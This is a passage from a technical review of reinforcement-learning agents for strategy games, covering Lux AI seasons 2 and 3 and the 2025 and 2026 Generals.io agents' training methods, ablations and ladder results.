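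Under PPO, all orders in a turn share one advantage, including those that contributed nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they argue that central control avoids the problem of working out which unit deserves credit for a win. Central control does provide a large amount of data for the shared filters. A team of 300 workers receives tens of thousands of orders in a game, and the credit and blame given to useless orders should average out over many games if those orders are as common in defeats as in victories. Central control also means a designer no longer has to decide how much to reward each worker for helping the others.

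### Season 2: a less successful transfer

The second Lux AI season, in 2023, used 48 × 48 maps. *Centralized control for multi-agent RL in a complex Real-Time-Strategy game* (2023) describes one entry trained through self-play. It notes that terrain, fleet size and the number of factories varied, and that different units had different actions. A later edition, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, tested how well methods handle increasing scale and complexity.

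One entrant tried to repeat the step from small maps to large ones by training a network first on 32 × 32 maps with one factory per team and then on the full game. According to the training log *Lux AI Season 2 Training*, this "wasn't as successful" as the run behind the submitted agent. The critic could accept both map sizes because it averaged over positions. However, the number of factories changed along with the map, and a policy that has supplied only one factory has not learned to divide its units between several. The amount of training may also matter. The submitted agent trained for 20 million steps, whereas the fine-tuning alone in the study by Chen and colleagues used 1 million Lux games of up to 360 turns each, or as many as 360 million steps.

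Large networks on large maps also use a lot of memory. Another log, *Lux S2 Action Masking and Prevention*, records a trial of the network design behind the season's best reinforcement-learning entry. The network used so much memory that the experimenter cut the batch size to about a quarter, which makes each update noisier.

### Season 3: rules that change between games

For the third season, in 2024–25, the organisers kept the map at 24 × 24 cells and randomised the rules. Two teams of spaceships play five matches of 100 steps each, and the team that wins more matches wins the game. Lux AI Challenge's *Lux AI Season 3 Specs* lists eleven random parameters, such as how far ships can see and how much energy a move uses. These allow about 145 million combinations in the test version of the rules. Most values are hidden from the players, but they stay the same for all five matches.

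Ships score by standing on certain tiles near relics. A random pattern determines which tiles in a 5 × 5 block score points, and a team can find those tiles only by trying them. In *Lux AI Season 3*, Tao, Kumar and colleagues expected the strongest agents to play the first match badly because they were exploring, then win the other four easily. A policy without memory cannot use in later matches what it found in the first, however many maps it has trained on.

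*Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (Shih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measures such adaptation as the win rate in the fifth match minus the win rate in the first. Its agent, HORIZON, trains with PPO and has one memory that restarts with every match and another that lasts the whole game. The agent also earns a bonus for reducing its uncertainty about hidden parameters and scoring tiles, and the bonus shrinks from match to match. The table covers 500 games with new parameters.

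| Agent | Matches won (%) | Change from match 1 to match 5 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' rule-based starter program | 41 | +2 |
| PPO without memory | 52 | +3 |
| PPO with memory across matches | 64 | +10 |
| HORIZON | 72 | +16 |
| HORIZON without its two memories | 63 | +7 |
| HORIZON without the exploration bonus | 66 | +8 |
| HORIZON without opponent-specific policies | 68 | +14 |

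With 500 games, each change is uncertain by up to about 6 points, so HORIZON clearly improved but the agent without memory may not have. Memory and the exploration bonus seem to account for much of HORIZON's improvement. Removing the part that chooses a policy to suit the opponent made little difference, so the agent probably adapted more to the map and rules than to the opponent. Shih and colleagues compared HORIZON only with the starter program and agents they had trained themselves, so its strength against the competition's best entries is unknown.

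An agent can also estimate the hidden rules with formulas instead of learning to remember them. Uto, competing as kuto_bopro, finished ninth with a program that did this (kuto_bopro, 2025, in *NeurIPS 2024*). It used its observations to estimate four hidden parameters and how uncertain each estimate was, and gave these figures to a per-cell network as inputs. The program separately calculated how likely each tile was to score. The network had learned its moves from 7,935 games won by Frog Parade, one of the top teams, and then from another 1,550 games that included losses.

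The network still scored each ship's moves separately, so several ships might have chosen the same cell. An optimisation step assigned all the orders together and penalised sending two ships to the same cell. This gave the ships some of the coordination that per-cell outputs lack, without requiring the network to have seen the same number and arrangement of ships before.

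## Generals.io: superhuman play on randomly generated maps

Generals.io is the strongest evidence that reinforcement-learning agents can play well on random maps. In 2026, an agent trained only by self-play ranked first on the game's public two-player ladder, where every game uses a new map. An earlier agent, which relied on human games and extra rewards, had reached only the top 25.

### A deterministic game on unfamiliar ground

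Each player starts with a single cell, the general, and wins by capturing the other player's general. On each half-second turn, a player moves either half of a cell's units or all but one of them to a neighbouring cell. When armies meet, they cancel each other out unit for unit, and the larger army keeps the difference. Generals and captured castles each produce a unit every second turn, and every 50 turns each cell a player owns gains one. Taking a castle uses up 40 units or more, which leaves the player weaker until the castle's production makes up for the loss. Players see only their own cells and the cells around them, plus the opponent's total land and army.

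Each map has up to 23 × 23 cells, about 20% of them mountains, and 9 to 11 castles. The rules involve no chance, so only the map and the starting positions are random. A memorised list of orders could win some of SMAC's fixed battles, but in Generals.io it would soon fail because the mountains are in different places each game.

### The 2025 agent: human games and extra rewards

On a full-size map, an untrained agent almost never finds and captures the enemy general, so it has almost no wins to learn from. In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid (2025) avoided this problem by training on human games first. From 347,000 recorded games, they kept 16,320 that were not too long and had at least one strong player. They then trained a convolutional network with per-cell outputs to predict the players' moves. Straka later wrote in *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement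 learning*, which describes the development of both agents, that imitation alone was enough to reach roughly the top 150 on the ladder.

Self-play with PPO raised the agent to the top 100, but it always settled on the same aggressive style, which good defenders could beat. Straka and Schmid therefore added rewards for gaining a material advantage. They gave every position s a potential φ(s), which is high when the agent has more land, units and castles than its opponent. A move from s to s′ then earns

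r + φ(s′) − φ(s),

where r is the ordinary reward for winning or losing. Over the rest of the game, the potentials in between cancel. If the potential at the end counts as zero, the total bonus from position s onwards is −φ(s), whatever the agent does next. The extra reward therefore leaves the best policy unchanged, but the agent gets feedback after every move instead of only at the end. In practice it still affected the style of play, because training stopped long before reaching the best policy.

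Straka and Schmid also trained the agent against its three most recent predecessors instead of a single opponent. They ran 2,000 games between each pair of versions. The self-play agent beat the imitator in 69% of games, the agent with extra rewards beat the self-play agent in 72%, and the agent trained against three opponents beat the agent with extra rewards in 70%.

The finished agent won 54.8% of 529 games against Human.exe, a hand-written program that had been the strongest bot, but only about 10% against the top five human players. In a few games, it failed to deal with the layout of the map, and its armies got stuck in dead ends between mountains. Straka and Schmid suspect that the network could not work out walking distances and treated some blocked routes as open.

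### The 2026 agent: more games and fewer aids

Straka came to see the human games and extra rewards as workarounds for a slow simulator. For *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, he and his co-authors Viliam Lisý and Martin Schmid rewrote the simulator to run on graphics cards and dropped both workarounds.

| | 2025 agent | 2026 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Convolutional | Transformer with 15.4 million parameters |
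| Starting point | Imitation of human players | Random weights |
| Reward | Win or loss, plus material advantage | Win or loss |
| Training opponent | Three recent predecessors | Itself |
| Self-play training | 36 hours on one graphics card | 7 days on four graphics cards |
| Turns played in training | About 143 million | About 40 billion |
| Best place on the ladder | Top 25 | First |

The transformer pads every map to 24 × 24 cells, marks the padding as mountains, and divides the result into 64 blocks of 3 × 3 cells. Attention relates every block to every other, so information can cross the whole map in one layer. This could help with the distances that the convolutional network seemed to misjudge, but Straka, Lisý and Schmid did not test the new agent specifically on dead ends. The network has no learned memory, but its inputs record where the agent has seen castles, mountains and enemy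 units, and how long ago it last saw the enemy units.

The 2026 agent also trains without a discount, so a win is worth the same whenever it comes. This avoids the problem in microRTS, where a win hundreds of steps away had almost no value at the start of a game. Straka adds that discounting distorts play, because a losing agent would stall to postpone defeat and a winning one would take risks to finish sooner.

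The two agents differ in almost every respect, so their results alone do not show which change mattered most. Separate experiments tested some components of the 2026 agent.

### Starting with the generals close together

An agent that starts from random weights and is rewarded only for wins and losses needs a way to win its first games. Straka, Lisý and Schmid made this easier by placing the two generals close together at first, where even random moves have a fair chance of reaching the enemy general. They increased the distance, measured in steps around the mountains, over five stages: 2 to 6, 4 to 8, 6 to 13, 11 to 17, and 17 to 28.

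The agent moved to the next stage when it won at least 60% of 512 test games against an opponent that moved at random. A game ends as a draw after 2,048 turns if neither general is captured, so the agent had to learn to find the opponent's general. An agent with any skill could pass this test easily, so most of the week's training probably took place in the last stage.

Like the easy levels in Frogs, the short distances between generals produce early rewards. But unlike Prioritized Level Replay, the method adjusts only one property of the map and does not have to score individual maps. The last stage matches the ladder, where the generals are at least 17 steps apart, so the agent does not finish training on unusual maps. Straka, Lisý and Schmid did not train an agent without the curriculum, so the curriculum's contribution is unknown.

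### Learning from the most surprising moves

Many games are decided long before they end. If a player far ahead goes on to win, the critic has already predicted the result, so the last few hundred moves have advantages close to zero, and training on them takes time but barely changes the policy.

The 2026 agent therefore trains only on the 25% of moves with the largest advantages, positive or negative. The technique comes from *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025). Their agent cost a few thousand dollars and far surpassed the best humans at Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. Stratego always uses the same board, so the technique was not developed to handle random maps.

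Straka, Lisý and Schmid compared four settings on 18 × 18 maps, with five training runs each on a single graphics card. They measured strength in Elo points, where a 100-point lead means an expected score of 64%. The ranges in the table are standard errors.

| Moves kept | Iterations in 24 hours | Elo after 24 hours | Elo after the same number of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9,448 | 1,991 ± 88 | 1,557 ± 236 |
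| 50% | 6,870 | 1,956 ± 26 | 1,855 ± 65 |
| 75% | 5,401 | 1,898 ± 38 | 1,827 ± 46 |
| 100% | 4,437 | 1,748 ± 13 | 1,748 ± 13 |

After a day, the agents trained on 25% of the moves led those trained on all moves by 243 points on average, an expected score of about 80%. Much of this lead comes from speed, because an iteration took about 9 seconds instead of 20. After equal numbers of turns, the 50% and 75% settings still led training on all moves by about 100 and 80 points. Two of the five runs at 25% had barely begun to learn by that point, and one of them finished the day below every unfiltered run. The experiment is therefore good evidence for filtering but not for 25% in particular, since the differences between the three filtered settings were within noise. Runs on four graphics cards were more stable.

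Prioritized Level Replay also uses large advantages, but to choose which levels the agent plays. Filtering happens after the games, so the agent still plays each kind of map as often as the generator produces it.

But filtering can bias learning. Suppose a move gains 0.1 in 90% of cases and loses 0.9 in the other 10%, so its average advantage is zero. If the filter keeps only values that are large in magnitude, training includes the losses but not the gains and discourages a move that is no worse than average. The results suggest that filtering helped more than this bias hurt.

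### Averaging the parameters

The network that played on the ladder was a running average of the networks produced during training. After each iteration, the averaged parameters became

0.999 × (previous average) + 0.001 × (current parameters).

Each iteration's influence on the average falls to 37% of its initial value after another 1,000 iterations, so the average mainly reflects the last few thousand of the 38,000 iterations used to train the deployed agent. Training continues from the current parameters and does not use the average.

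In three full-scale runs, the averaged network was still about 30 Elo points stronger than the current one after six days, which corresponds to an expected score of 54%. The gain is small, but averaging adds almost no overhead.

### Wins and losses as the only reward

The 2026 agent shows that rewards for material advantage are unnecessary, but they can still help. Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained four agents with such rewards and four without, again on 18 × 18 maps. The extra rewards made the agents slightly weaker on average for the first 1,500 iterations and then clearly stronger. At 5,000 iterations, agents with the extra rewards won 75% of their games against agents without them.

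By 10,000 iterations, the average lead had fallen from 149 to 93 Elo points. The agents were now equally strong in two of the four pairs, and the agent with extra rewards led by 152 and 219 points in the other two. The first version of the paper, based on three runs, had instead reported that extra rewards destabilised training late on, and Straka's account repeats this. The newer experiment suggests that extra rewards speed up learning and that the advantage may fade. It stopped at about a quarter of the deployed agent's iterations, so it does not show whether the advantage would have disappeared.

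### Results on the ladder

From April 8 to June 8, 2026, a fixed version of the agent played 1,147 rated games against 173 accounts and won 82.5% of them. It held first place in all ten weekly standings that overlapped this period. It won all 13 of its rated games against Human.exe.

The agent's records against the two strongest humans, which include some later games up to September 20, were 189–67 and 32–18. Its win rates were therefore 74%, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, and 64%, with a margin of about 13 points, which makes the second record weaker evidence by itself. Some of the agent's losses may be due to unlucky maps, because the generator gives both players a nearby castle but not equal terrain.

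Straka, Lisý and Schmid also recalculated the ratings from all 173,776 usable ladder games in the two months. They tried three settings for how quickly ratings respond to new results, and the agent came first with all of them. Its lead over the next-best player was statistically clear only with the slowest setting, which takes the most past games into account. By the time Straka wrote his account, the agent had slipped to second place as others built on the published code.

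These games test zero-shot transfer to new maps and new opponents together. The agent had never trained against a human or another program, and its parameters stayed fixed throughout. The generalisation gap can't be measured because the same opponents did not play the agent on its training maps, but it outperformed the best humans on unseen maps.

The final agent came from a single training run. Three other full-scale runs reached similar strength with different schedules for the learning rate and for the bonus that encourages varied moves, so the method does not seem to depend on one particular choice of these settings.

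### How many maps the agent trained on

On one graphics card, the new simulator can run 42.8 million frames per second, where a frame is one turn of one game. The 2025 simulator ran about 3,500 per second on a 12-core processor. The new simulator's benchmark used random moves, because choosing moves with a network takes much longer.

The number of games in training follows from the settings. Each of the four graphics cards ran 512 games in parallel for 512 turns per iteration, and the deployed network came from iteration 38,000:

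4 × 512 × 512 × 38,000 ≈ 40 billion turns.

If a training game lasts 730 turns on average, this makes about 55 million games. The result depends on that assumption. Ranked games on the ladder average 388 turns, which would give about 103 million games. Since games end after 2,048 turns at the latest, there must have been at least 19 million or so. (Straka's account gives a total of 260 billion time steps, which is more than three times what these settings produce even if each player's moves count separately.)

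The number of distinct maps may be much lower. According to the simulator's documentation (strakam, *Generals.io Bots*), the simulator generates a shared pool of maps once and starts each new game from that pool. The size of the pool used in training is not public. With a million maps, each would have come up about 55 times, and with 10,000, about 5,500 times. So 55 million is an upper limit on the number of different maps the agent encountered, assuming 730 turns.

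At 3,500 frames per second, the old simulator would have needed about 130 days to produce all 40 billion turns. At its benchmark speed, the faster simulator could have produced them on one graphics card in about 16 minutes, so nearly all of the week went into running and training the network.

Each update of the Generals.io agent also used games from many maps. With 2,048 games running in parallel, good and bad starting positions largely average out within a batch if the map pool is varied. By contrast, Lemos and colleagues trained their microRTS generalist on games from only one map in each update.

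The 2025 agent trained for 143 million turns, or about 195,000 games of 730 turns. If most of those games had different maps, it saw far more maps than the Procgen agents, which needed at most 10,000 levels. Its weaknesses therefore probably came from too little practice or from its network, rather than from too few maps. This comparison is only suggestive, because map variety means different things in Generals.io and Procgen.

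### What the agent can rely on

The simulator reproduces the terrain statistics of the Generals.io website, so the agent played on the same kinds of maps on the ladder as in training. Its ladder games were therefore the easiest kind of transfer test.

There is direct evidence that the agent uses what these maps have in common. Straka, Lisý and Schmid examined which parts of the map the critic's output attends to, and found one component that seems to track the hidden enemy general. On the first turn of one game, its attention formed a band around the agent's starting position, at the distance where the generator could have placed the enemy. After first contact, its attention narrowed to three likely locations, and by turn 55 it had settled on the right one, before the agent saw the general. The same pattern appeared in many other games. Most components had no such clear role, but this one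 suggests that the agent would at first look in the wrong places if a different generator put the generals 10 steps apart.

The range of map sizes is also narrow. Training maps had sides of 17 to 23 cells, so the largest had less than twice the area of the smallest, compared with seven times in Lux AI. A 30 × 30 map would not fit into the network's input. The experiments on 18 × 18 maps tested agents on that same size, so they offer no evidence about transfer between sizes.

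Generals.io also avoids much of the difficulty of commanding a growing army. A player may own hundreds of cells with units on them, but can move only one stack per turn. With 200 movable stacks and eight possible moves for each, the player has at most 1,600 options. If all 200 stacks could move at once, as units can in microRTS and Lux AI, there would be 8^200 combinations, or more than 10^180. The agent still has to coordinate its armies over time.

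The agent learned and played only the two-player game. The simulator also supports teams of two and free-for-all games, and Straka, Lisý and Schmid name these modes as the next step. With more than two players, harming one opponent does not necessarily help the agent.

It is also unclear how well agents cope with changes to the rules. According to Arnold, who finished third of 116 in the first phase of a 2026 bot competition, the organisers modified Generals.io so that entrants could not simply reuse existing bots. This shows that the organisers expected existing bots to play worse under the new rules, but it does not measure how badly an unchanged agent would play.

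No experiment varied the number of training maps. The agent may have needed millions of different maps, or a few thousand might have been enough with the same amount of training. Researchers could test this by changing only the size of the pool from which the simulator already draws its games.
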